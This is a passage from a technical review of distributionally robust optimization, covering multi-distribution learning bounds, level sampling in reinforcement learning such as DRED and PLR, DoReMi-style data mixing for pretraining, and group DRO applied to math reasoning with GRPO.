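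Estimating an expected loss is difficult when every input occurs only once. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly between similar inputs, so a cluster of high losses counts for more than an isolated one. In a toy regression problem, only marginal DRO found a line that fitted both halves of the data. Some Wasserstein balls impose a similar restriction by forbidding changes to labels.

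*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) gives a general reason for such restrictions. An uncertainty set is useful only if it covers the test distributions of interest and some model can do well on both, which often means holding the labels fixed for given inputs. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) shows the harm in ignoring what is known about a shift. As the test data in its example move further from the training data, a ball wide enough to cover them makes an overcautious decision increasingly likely, whereas a method that uses the structure of the shift makes it less likely.

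The restriction can also be wrong. Duchi and colleagues mention predicting whether people will reoffend from an input such as the type of crime. If groups differ in income or location and the data don't record this, people with the same input may reoffend at different rates in different groups. If the adversary can't change those rates, the method will underestimate the worst group's loss. Duchi and colleagues therefore extend their method to let the rates change within a limit, which the developer must also choose.

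## Fresh samples from the worst group: what adaptive sampling saves

An uncertainty set limits what the adversary can emphasize, but how much that emphasis helps also depends on the supply of examples. Group DRO could only reuse the same 56 waterbirds on land, whereas a simulator or a hospital that is still admitting patients can supply new examples. Multi-distribution learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs if it can request them from any group at any time.

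### One classifier for many hospitals

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, give the example of hospitals that serve different populations and want to share one classifier for a disease. The classifier's error rate should be at most $\epsilon$ at every hospital. The paper assumes that some classifier makes no errors at any of them.

The obvious approach is to collect enough data at each hospital to learn the task there, which takes $k$ times as much data for $k$ hospitals as for one. Pooling a smaller sample doesn't work because a low average error doesn't guarantee a low error at every hospital. With 100 hospitals, the average error could be 1% even if the classifier is always wrong at one hospital and always right at the others. Guaranteeing at most 1% error at every hospital would require an average error of 0.01%, which again takes about 100 times as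 much data.

Their simpler algorithm lets hospitals end up with different classifiers:

1. Draw data equally from all hospitals that don't have a classifier yet, and learn one with an average error of at most $\epsilon/4$.
2. Test it on a small new sample from each of these hospitals.
3. Give it to every hospital where it passes, and repeat with the rest.

If the average error is $\epsilon/4$, the error can exceed $\epsilon/2$ at no more than half of the hospitals, so each round leaves at most half of the remaining hospitals for the next. Seven rounds are enough for 100 hospitals.

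A single shared classifier is harder to learn, since a classifier from a later round may fail at a hospital that passed earlier. Blum and colleagues keep drawing data from all the hospitals and combine the classifiers by majority vote. They ensure that at each hospital, at least 60% of the classifiers have an error of at most $\epsilon/6$. The vote can be wrong about a patient only if at least a sixth of these classifiers are wrong, which happens for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of patients. If the number of hospitals isn't too large compared with the complexity of the classifiers, this takes about $\ln^2 k$ times as much data as one hospital would. Chen, Zhang and Zhou reduced the factor to $\ln k$ in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (2018).

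### A game over where to sample next

Few real tasks have a perfect classifier. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, drop that assumption and treat the problem as a game. The learner keeps a probability for every model in a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, and the adversary keeps a weight for each of $k$ groups. The game runs in blocks of $k$ rounds:

1. At the start of a block, draw one example from every group and keep these examples for the whole block.
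2. In each round, pick a group at random according to the adversary's weights and draw a new example from it.
3. Multiply each model's probability by $\exp(-\eta \times \text{loss})$, using its loss on the new example, and rescale.
4. Measure the learner's expected loss on the block's example from each group, raise the weights of the groups with high losses, and rescale.

The adversary uses the same kind of multiplicative update as group DRO, but here, as in NCC, most new examples come from the groups with the most weight.

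The result is a mixture of models, the average of the learner's probabilities over all rounds. To classify a case, the user picks a model at random from this mixture. For losses between 0 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on the worst group is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. The number of examples this takes is

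$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + k\log(k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models and $O$ hides a constant factor. They also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no algorithm can do much better on every problem.

If a learner instead draws the same number of examples from each group in advance, it needs on the order of $k\log|\mathcal{H}|/\epsilon^2$, as Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. Suppose there are 100 groups and $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is 1,000. Leaving out the constants and $\delta$, the two totals are

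$$\frac{1{,}000 + 100 \ln 100}{\epsilon^2} \approx \frac{1{,}460}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{100{,}000}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon$ = 0.1, this is 146,000 examples with adaptive sampling and 10 million without.

### Where the saving comes from

Learning a good model takes far more data than measuring how well a given model does. Each example from the adversary's mixture provides information about every model, so the learner needs the 1,000 examples only once for the whole mixture. The adversary needs an example from each of the $k$ groups to compare them, but it can reuse those examples for $k$ rounds. Each round therefore uses two new examples on average, one for the learner and one for the adversary. In the calculation above, measurement accounts for 460 of the 1,460 examples, or fewer than five per group.

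Separate sampling needs more samples because it accurately estimates every model's loss on every group. Most of those models are poor, and there is no need to estimate their losses precisely.

The constants matter, however. For $\delta$ = 5%, the algorithm's rounds use about 2.6 million$/\epsilon^2$ examples in this case. A textbook bound for separate sampling, from Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 200,000$/\epsilon^2$. With these constants, the adaptive guarantee can be better only with more than about 320 groups. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the algorithm may need much less data in practice. The formulas are a better guide to how data requirements grow than to how much data a particular project needs.

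The bound also assumes that someone has defined the groups and that each can supply as many examples as the algorithm requests. If every maze layout were a group, a million layouts would make $k \ln k$ about 13.8 million, and nearly all the effort would go into measurement. The guarantee is also relative to the best single model, so if no model does well on all the groups, adaptive sampling produces a poor compromise with few samples.

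Zhang, Zhan and colleagues extended the saving to infinite classes of models, as did Peng (2023) independently in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. Both measure the size of a class by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. About $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough, apart from factors that grow slowly.

These guarantees are for a random mixture of models, while ordinary training produces one network. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved that an algorithm that must return one fixed model from the class needs on the order of $dk/\epsilon^2$ examples on some problems, so adaptive sampling saves nothing there. A majority vote over the mixture gives a fixed classifier, but its worst-group error is only guaranteed to be at most twice the best achievable, plus $\epsilon$. If the best achievable is 10% and $\epsilon$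 is 1%, that bound is 21%.

### Resampling a fixed dataset

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also adapted their algorithm to neural networks and tested it on the datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used. They simulated requests for new data by drawing again from the existing training set, so the experiment compares scaling a group's gradients, as group DRO does, with drawing from that group more often. These are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

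| Training | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, resampling | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, resampling | MultiNLI, group DRO | MultiNLI, resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 76.9 | 86.4 | 41.7 | 88.9 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| Strong penalty | 84.6 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 88.8 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 85.8 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 90.6 | 77.7 | 43.1 |

Resampling did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and on images it depended much less on regularization. They suggest that scaling the gradients leaves the adversary too weak. The CelebA result under the usual training is surprising because Zhai and colleagues' theory implies that weighting stops mattering once a network fits all its data. These networks don't meet the theory's assumptions, however. On MultiNLI with early stopping, resampling fell well below even ERM's 66.0%, so it isn't a safe replacement everywhere.

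### How often the learner must ask again

A simulator can change what it generates after every step, but a hospital can't collect new data each time the weights change. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many rounds of requests the saving requires. They found that when a perfect classifier exists, $r$ rounds need roughly $d\,k^{c/r}/\epsilon$ examples, with $c$ between 1 and 2. One round needs as many examples as sampling each group separately. Three rounds reduce the factor of $k$ to about $\sqrt{k}$, so with 100 groups it falls from 100 to about 10.

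A simplified version of their hardest case shows why the number of rounds matters. Of 100 groups, 89 need $d/100$ examples each, ten need $d/10$, and one needs $d$, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With three rounds, it can draw $d/100$ from every group, then $d/10$ from each of the 11 it hasn't learned, then $d$ from the last one, for a total of 3.1$d$ examples. With only two rounds, it has to draw either $d/10$ from all 100 groups at the start or $d$ from all 11 remaining groups at the end, and either choice takes more than 10$d$ examples.

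They showed that when no perfect classifier exists, about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds are enough for the full saving, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier algorithm by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues takes on the order of $\log(k)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or about 46,000 for 100 groups and $\epsilon$ = 1%.

### Noisy labels reduce the saving

*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) considers groups that share a best classifier but have some wrong labels. For a single group with a fixed noise rate, learning takes about $d/\epsilon$ examples, much as it would with clean labels. Most of the examples now go to checking whether a classifier is good enough. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ examples per group.

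Suppose $d$ is 1,000, $\epsilon$ is 1% and there are 100 groups. Ignoring constants, learning takes 100,000 examples and checking takes a million, compared with 10 million for learning every group separately. Adaptive sampling now reduces the number of examples by a factor of nine instead of about 90. If $d$ were 50, learning a group from scratch would take only 5,000 examples, fewer than checking it, and adaptive sampling would save nothing. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra sampling in general, even if it may return a different classifier for each group.

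They also show that minimizing regret, which means coming close to each group's own lowest error, is harder when that error is unknown and takes at least $k\sqrt{d}/\epsilon$ additional samples. They cite an earlier result for groups that don't share a good classifier: if it takes $m$ classifiers to cover all the groups, learning takes $m$ times as many samples. Learning 100 groups together therefore has no advantage over learning each one separately if they need 100 different classifiers.

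### Replaying a limited set of levels

Reinforcement learning often falls between having a fixed dataset and having an unlimited supply of fresh samples. A developer may have a few hundred levels that represent the real task. The agent can play each level any number of times and get new experience every time, but it can also memorize the levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the extreme case: agents trained on a single level for 30 million steps did well on it but remained poor on unseen levels.

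Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, studied how adaptive sampling affects this. An agent that recognizes a maze from its first view can go straight to where the goal was last time. It then has no need to learn the signs that would lead it to the goal in a new maze. For a set $L$ of $|L|$ training levels, a known bound on the gap between training and test returns is

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)},$$

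where $D$ is the range of possible returns and $I(L;\pi)$, the mutual information, measures how much the agent's choice of actions reveals about which level it is in. More levels lower the bound, and so does an agent that treats different levels alike.

The agents trained on 200 levels of each of 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark. To measure memorization, a simple classifier was trained to name the current level from the activity inside the agent's network. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Prioritized level replay (PLR) scored levels by value loss, the average error in the agent's predictions of its own return. Test scores are relative to uniform sampling.

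| Sampling of levels | Level correctly identified | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 49% | 100% |
| High value loss | 35% | 130% |
| Hard for the classifier to identify | 19% | 97% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the middle row as follows. Two levels can look the same for a while and still lead to different returns, so an agent can predict every return exactly only if it knows which level it is in. A very low value loss on a level therefore suggests that the agent has memorized it, and PLR plays such levels less often. Avoiding recognizable levels altogether reduced memorization further, but the agents learned less, and their test scores were no better than with uniform sampling.

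The results for individual games are less consistent. In Bigfish, value-loss sampling cut identification from 67% to 17% and nearly tripled the test score. In Maze, where the agent always sees the whole layout, identification stayed near 70% and the score barely changed. In Dodgeball, the test score improved from 1.6 to 2.3 even though identification rose from 45% to 63%, so less memorization can't be the only reason adaptive sampling helps.

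In three games, PLR didn't help on new levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In one of them, Miner, the agent did well on the mix of levels PLR chose but worse on an equal mix. Adding more training levels didn't fix this, because the sampler kept shifting the distribution.

### Generating levels close to the originals

New levels make memorization harder, but a generator can produce levels that belong to a different task. Garcin and colleagues built a maze task to test this. Moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it, so an agent that sees only nearby squares should follow the moss. A generator that scatters moss and lava at random produces solvable mazes in which this rule is useless. Breaking the correlation between birds and backgrounds would help in Waterbirds, but the agent in this maze should learn the correlation between moss and the goal.

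Their method, DRED (data-regularised environment design), starts from 512 mazes drawn from the intended task:

1. Before training, fit an autoencoder to the 512 mazes, as DRAGEN does with its environments.
2. During training, blend the compressed descriptions of pairs of mazes and turn the blends into new mazes.
3. Let the agent try each new maze without learning from it. Store the maze if the agent solves it at least once and its value loss is high enough.
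4. Train mostly on the original mazes at first, and gradually move to sampling from the whole collection.

The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. Held-out mazes come from the same distribution as the 512. The edge cases have much less moss, and half of them also have much more lava, so mazes like these would almost never appear among the 512. The large mazes have nine times the area. Drift measures how much the positions of moss, lava and other tiles relative to the goal differ between the sampled levels and the 512 originals, with 0 for a perfect match.

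| Training | Original 512 | Held-out | Edge cases | Large | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRED | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 | 0.11 |
| DRED with random edits | 98 | 89 | 80 | 34 | 0.16 |
| PLR on the 512 | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Uniform sampling of the 512 | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| ACCEL, starting from the 512 | 66 | 57 | 41 | 13 | 0.29 |
| Domain randomization | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 | 0.42 |
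| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | 28 | 29 | 19 | 2 | 0.46 |

Agents that trained only on the 512 mazes solved nearly all of them but failed on more than a fifth of the held-out ones. ACCEL and robust PLR did badly on both training and test mazes, so there was almost no gap between the two. They did well on the levels they had sampled, so they had learned a different task. PLR's training distribution drifted more than DRED's even though PLR used only the original 512 mazes, so reweighting alone can distort a distribution more than adding well-chosen new levels does.

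Most of DRED's gain over ACCEL seems to come from step 4, which favors the original mazes early in training, rather than from the learned generator. The variant in the second row uses ACCEL's random edits instead of the generator and still reaches 89% on held-out mazes. ACCEL reaches only 57% when it starts from the same 512 mazes and makes the same edits without favoring the originals.

Garcin and colleagues designed the task so that drift would hurt performance, and the other level generators had no information about the intended distribution. DRED's advantage would presumably be smaller where any solvable maze is a fair test. DRED also requires a representative starting sample. Blending 512 mazes produced enough variety for the edge cases, but DRED, like DRAGEN, can miss kinds of level that are absent from its data. The rule in step 3 also excludes any new maze that the agent can't yet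 solve, however relevant it is.

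## Pretraining text: worst-case weights for data sources

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses text from many sources, such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The developer has to decide what share each source gets, but testing many mixtures at full size costs too much. One proposal is to train a small model with group DRO, letting the adversary set the shares, and then use those shares to train a large model. Group DRO is normally used to produce a robust model, but here the developer keeps only the source weights, so the method works only if weights found while training the small model also suit the large one.

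### Reviews, news and a baseline for each topic

The idea grew out of work on robust models. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured how much unrelated training text can raise a language model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity rose to 43 when reviews made up only 10% of the training text and news made up the rest.

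Their method, topic CVaR, automatically sorts sentences into ten topics and lets an adversary choose the mixture of topics. No topic's weight can be more than $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training text. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20% and three topics have shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, with the smallest topic doing worst and the largest doing best. The adversary then gives half the weight to the smallest topic, half to the middle one and none to the largest. When Oren and colleagues let the adversary pick single sentences instead, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst cases could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

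They also subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss, because news is harder to predict than reviews even for a perfect model. The baseline is the loss of a simple model, fitted to each topic, that predicts each word from the one before it. Suppose the language model has a loss of 5.0 on news and 4.2 on reviews, and the baselines are 5.4 and 4.1. The differences are −0.4 and 0.1, so the adversary picks reviews. The simple model overestimates the best achievable loss, but the ranking of topics stays the same if the overestimate is about the same for each one.

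In the main experiment, Oren and colleagues kept 500,000 review sentences and added increasing amounts of news. When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on new reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase caused by the news. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text, it lowered perplexity by 4 points. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on news and did worse on reviews.

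### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a similar objective to choose data for a much larger model. Their main dataset was the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, whose creators had set the default weights by judgment. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, treating each source as a group and scoring it by how far the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's. Average the source weights over the whole of this training.
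3. Draw a new training set according to the averaged weights, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

With source weights $w_i$ and average losses $L_i$, the second step solves

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_i w_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{reference})\right].$$

The weights follow the multiplicative rule of group DRO, with a step size of 1. If two sources start at 50% each and their excess losses stay at 0.3 and 0.1, the first source's weight rises to 55% after one step and 88% after ten. Weights that move this fast are noisy, which is one reason to average them.

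Unlike the formula, the code counts a token (a word or piece of a word) as zero whenever the proxy does better on it than the reference model. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of the tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half. The average difference is zero, but the code gives a score of 0.25. A source can therefore gain weight merely because two equally good models do well on different tokens.

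Xie and colleagues used the weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on five tasks that each provided one worked example and required an exact answer. Its average accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with the default weights. It passed that model's final accuracy after 75,000 of its 200,000 training steps. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

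DoReMi raised the weight of the Pile's main web-page collection from 11% to 61% and cut that of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Loss still fell on all 22 sources, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from very predictable sources and gains little from additional examples from very unpredictable ones.

They illustrate this with three artificial sources that use only three words. The first source always repeats one word, the second uses the words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the third uses them equally. The model initially gives every word the same probability, so it has nothing to learn from the third source. DoReMi gave the sources weights of 39%, 61% and 0%, and the resulting model beat one trained with equal weights on all three. With real sources, training on one can also improve predictions on another, as when web pages about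 physics make physics papers easier to predict.

### Different proxies, different weights

The gain of 6.5 points is the best of four results. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with smaller and larger proxies and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each set of weights.

| Proxy size | Accuracy | Average loss over sources | Loss on worst source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (default weights) | 20.0% | 1.64 | 1.71 |
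| 70 million | 21.1% | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 22.5% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 26.6% | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 22.4% | 1.54 | 1.58 |

All four sets of weights beat the default, but a proxy closer in size to the final model was not always better. The weights varied widely between proxies. With the 1-billion-parameter proxy, the main web collection got 12% instead of 61%, another web collection got 33% instead of 10%, and medical abstracts got 15% instead of 1%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have several stable solutions.

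The largest proxy was also a poor model, with a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. This included the worst source, even though group DRO had trained the proxy to avoid a high loss there. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because group DRO scales the loss on each source instead of drawing more text from it. That would fit the results on bird photographs, where resampling usually beat scaling. It is odd that a failed robust model still yielded useful weights, and this makes it harder to credit the worst-case objective for the improvement.

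DoReMi's weights also depend on the reference model. On GLaM, a Google dataset with fewer sources, Xie and colleagues began with a reference model trained on equal weights, then retrained it on DoReMi's weights and ran the procedure again. In the second round, the share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%, while forums fell from 16% to 4% and news from 10% to 2%. A third round left the weights almost unchanged. For training the large model, the first-round weights were no better than equal weights, but the second-round weights did about as well as weights tuned on the test tasks.

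Subtracting the reference loss is still necessary. In a test with a 280-million-parameter model, DoReMi lowered the loss on the worst source from 2.39 to 2.19. Without the reference model, the adversary gave more weight to the sources with the highest loss, and the loss on the worst source rose to 2.66.

But the reference model, like the held-out model that Mindermann and colleagues used, may have learned too little about a rare source. DoReMi could then give that source a low weight.

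Weights can also fail to carry over to a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile using a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The published DoReMi weights, computed with a vocabulary of 256,000, gave 0.7% worse perplexity than the default weights. Xie and colleagues then supplied weights recomputed for the smaller vocabulary, which gave 2.6% better perplexity than the default. Nobody had a firm explanation for the tokenizer's effect.

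*DoGE* (2023) also found that DoReMi's results depend on the small models used to produce its weights. It compared two sets of DoReMi weights with equal weights, and only one set gave better average perplexity. The paper attributes the difference to the capacity of the small models.

### Does the average improve?

DoReMi was compared mainly with the Pile's default weights, which are fairly easy to beat. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several mixing methods with stratified sampling, which here means taking equal amounts from every source. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity averaged over the sources. No earlier method beat stratified sampling on all six.

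DoReMi did better than stratified sampling on three mixtures, by at most 0.4 points, and worse on the other three. The largest gaps were 5.3 points on a mixture of code and web text, where stratified sampling scored 36.0, and 6.9 points on a mixture of web text, code and Wikipedia, where it scored 41.6.

Chen, Hu and colleagues explain such failures by each method's assumptions about how sources affect one another. DoReMi's rule for changing the weights makes sense as a way to lower the average loss only if training on a source helps with that source alone. But training on books may also help with web text, and training on code may help with technical discussions. The researchers measured these effects directly and found that methods with more accurate assumptions tended to do better, although the relationship was only moderate.

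They also tested weights from shorter rehearsal runs, because few developers have the compute for full-length ones. On all seven sources together, DoReMi's perplexity was 28.8 with weights from short runs and 27.1 with weights from full-length runs, compared with 26.4 for stratified sampling. On three of the smaller combinations, however, the short runs gave better weights than the full-length ones.

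Stratified sampling, which weights sources equally, can be a weaker baseline than sampling in proportion to each source's token count. Proportional sampling amounts to ERM on the whole dataset. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) compared these methods on models with 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 58.5% with proportional sampling, 57.5% with DoReMi weights for the right tokenizer, and 55.7% with equal weights. Equal weights become less attractive as training gets longer because they repeat small sources more often.

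DoReMi did slightly better in a more recent test. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from the Pile. DoReMi averaged 47.9% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for weights set by hand. Training on the main web collection alone, a much simpler choice, achieved nearly all of that gain, with an average of 47.8%.

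### Does the worst source improve?

These comparisons provide little evidence about performance on the worst source, which can improve even if the average does not. Most of the evidence that DoReMi's weights protect the worst source comes from the original experiments.

With the 280-million-parameter proxy, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss fell by 0.25 on the worst source and by 0.24 on average, so the benefit was not concentrated on the worst source. When the proxy and the final model were the same size, the loss on the worst source fell by 0.20 at 280 million parameters, did not change at 510 million, and fell by 0.05 at 760 million and 0.02 at 1 billion.

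The worst-source figures are also hard to distinguish from the averages, because the default model's losses on the 22 sources all lay between 1.58 and 1.71. Sources differed much more in the *DoGE* tests, where a model trained with equal weights had a perplexity of 8.7 on arXiv (a loss of 2.2) and 51.5 on books (a loss of 3.9). The better set of DoReMi weights lowered perplexity on books to 49.0 but raised it on arXiv to 10.1. A worst-case method would be expected to make this kind of trade, whereas in the original result every source improved.

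Albalak and colleagues provide indirect evidence on the same question by comparing four ways of weighting the Pile's 22 sources. The recomputed DoReMi weights came first on three sources, last on two, and in between on the other 17. The default weights came first on seven and last on seven. DoReMi thus avoided large relative failures, as intended. But Albalak and colleagues' own method, which changes the weights during the main training run and favors sources with high loss, had a better average and came first on nine sources.

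That method has no reference model, and it came last on four sources, including code, which has a low loss because it is predictable. *Adaptive Data Optimization* points out that favoring high losses can leave such sources undertrained. In its tests with small models, the same method had a loss of 1.54 on code, compared with 1.40 for a method that estimates how much further training can reduce each source's loss.

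### Data mixing in 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods fit a formula to many small experiments and don't use an adversary. *LinMix* (2026) describes the popular approach as training many small models on random mixtures and using regression to predict the best mixture. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) place DoReMi among the early methods, which they judge to transfer very poorly. Changing the model, the training settings or the list of sources means starting again with new proxies.

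Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how this worked for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For 24 topics, their standard recipe trains 75 proxies, each on a different mixture. It then fits a formula that predicts performance from the weights, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss averaged over 52 tasks. Nothing in this objective protects the worst task or source. The developers also limit how often any text may repeat, because a small source can fill a large share of training only if its text is repeated. *Olmix* mentions DoReMi as an alternative that has worked in some settings, but says that researchers generally consider the regression approach simpler to implement.

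The problem of transferring mixture weights from small models to large ones remains with regression. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained pairs of small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked at each size. The correlation was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million. Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of sources also depends on the amount of data, with some sources changing places when training used ten times as much text.

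In a second test, built around computer code and emails from the energy company Enron, this instability hurt the regression methods. RegMix, which had narrowly beaten DoReMi in the general test, scored 33.2%, compared with 38.2% for DoReMi and 37.7% for hand-set weights. Yuan and colleagues still consider DoReMi compute-intensive and unstable. Pretraining usually uses each text only once, so the measured losses are noisy and the weights swing widely.

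Recent worst-case methods often try to reduce these swings or redefine what needs protection. *GRAPE* (2025) gives more weight to the target tasks that are improving most slowly, then favors the training sources that help with those tasks. It therefore separates the groups that need protection from the data that can help them, while DoReMi treats them as the same. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far, much as the entropy term does in NCC, and applies it to further pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The paper calls this experiment preliminary and reports average rather than worst-case accuracy.

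*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses DRO after pretraining, when a model learns from several teacher models. It combines DRO with methods from robust statistics, because otherwise a few outliers can dominate the worst case.

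## Mathematics problems: worst-case sampling in language-model reinforcement learning

DoReMi computes its source weights with a small model and then fixes them for the large one. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining, an adversary can adjust the weights while the large model learns. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to mathematics problems in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They grouped the problems by their difficulty for the current model, which turns group DRO into a curriculum.

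### Scoring answers against each other

A program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, so developers can reward a language model for correct answers without asking people to judge them. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO gives answer $j$, with reward $r_j$, the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

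GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over the answers to that one problem. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The "group" in GRPO's name is the set of answers to one problem, whereas a group in group DRO is a set of problems.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the model gets one of its four answers to a problem right. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, and only a small penalty that keeps it close to its starting point still has an effect.

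### Ten bins of problems

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 14,100 problems. Their main method, Prompt-GDRO, measures difficulty by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. It works as follows:

1. Record whether any of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, and average this over recent visits to the problem.
2. Place the problem in one of ten bins (below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on). Move it later only if its average crosses a boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't keep shifting it.
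3. Update each bin's score $S_b$, a running average of the GRPO loss on its problems.
4. Multiply the advantages on each problem by the weight of its bin, and update the model.

The weight of bin $b$ is

$$w_b = \min\left(e^{0.65\, S_b},\; 15\right).$$

The exponential comes from group DRO, and the cap of 15 prevents extreme updates. The adversary is a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the options it has tried, here the bins in the current batch. It therefore spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all ten bins. To stop common bins from dominating, Panaganti and colleagues average the loss within each bin and divide it by the bin's share of the batch.

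Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these bins change membership as the model learns. A photograph of a waterbird on land stays in its group however well the model learns to classify it, so the group's accuracy can rise. A mathematics problem leaves the bottom bin once the model starts to solve it, so the bin's pass@8 always stays below about 10%, and progress shows up as a fall in the number of problems there. The paper's theory treats the bins as fixed within each training step, but the problems that make up the "worst group" change over a whole run.

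### Moving attempts instead of weights

A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many attempts the model makes at each problem instead of changing the weights. Each bin can get between 2 and 12 attempts per problem, as long as the average over the batch is four. The algorithm applies a penalty to each attempt, raising it when the batch uses too many attempts and lowering it when the batch uses too few.

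If one attempt at a problem in bin $b$ gives a gradient estimate with variance $v_b$, then averaging $n_b$ attempts reduces the variance to roughly $v_b/n_b$. Panaganti and colleagues proved that, for a fixed average number of attempts per problem, the average variance is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and problems get four attempts on average, the best split is two attempts for the first bin and six for the second. This lowers the average variance from 1.25, with four attempts each, to 1.0.

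This second algorithm picks the numbers of attempts that lower the loss, which is also the goal of the model's training, although the paper calls the algorithm an adversary. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two methods separately and have not yet combined them.

### Gains on benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in percent. The single-attempt columns show the average of the paper's scores on six benchmarks, counting two years of the AIME contest as one benchmark.

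| Model size | pass@8, GRPO | pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | pass@8, Rollout-GDRO | Single attempt, GRPO | Single attempt, Prompt-GDRO | Single attempt, Rollout-GDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

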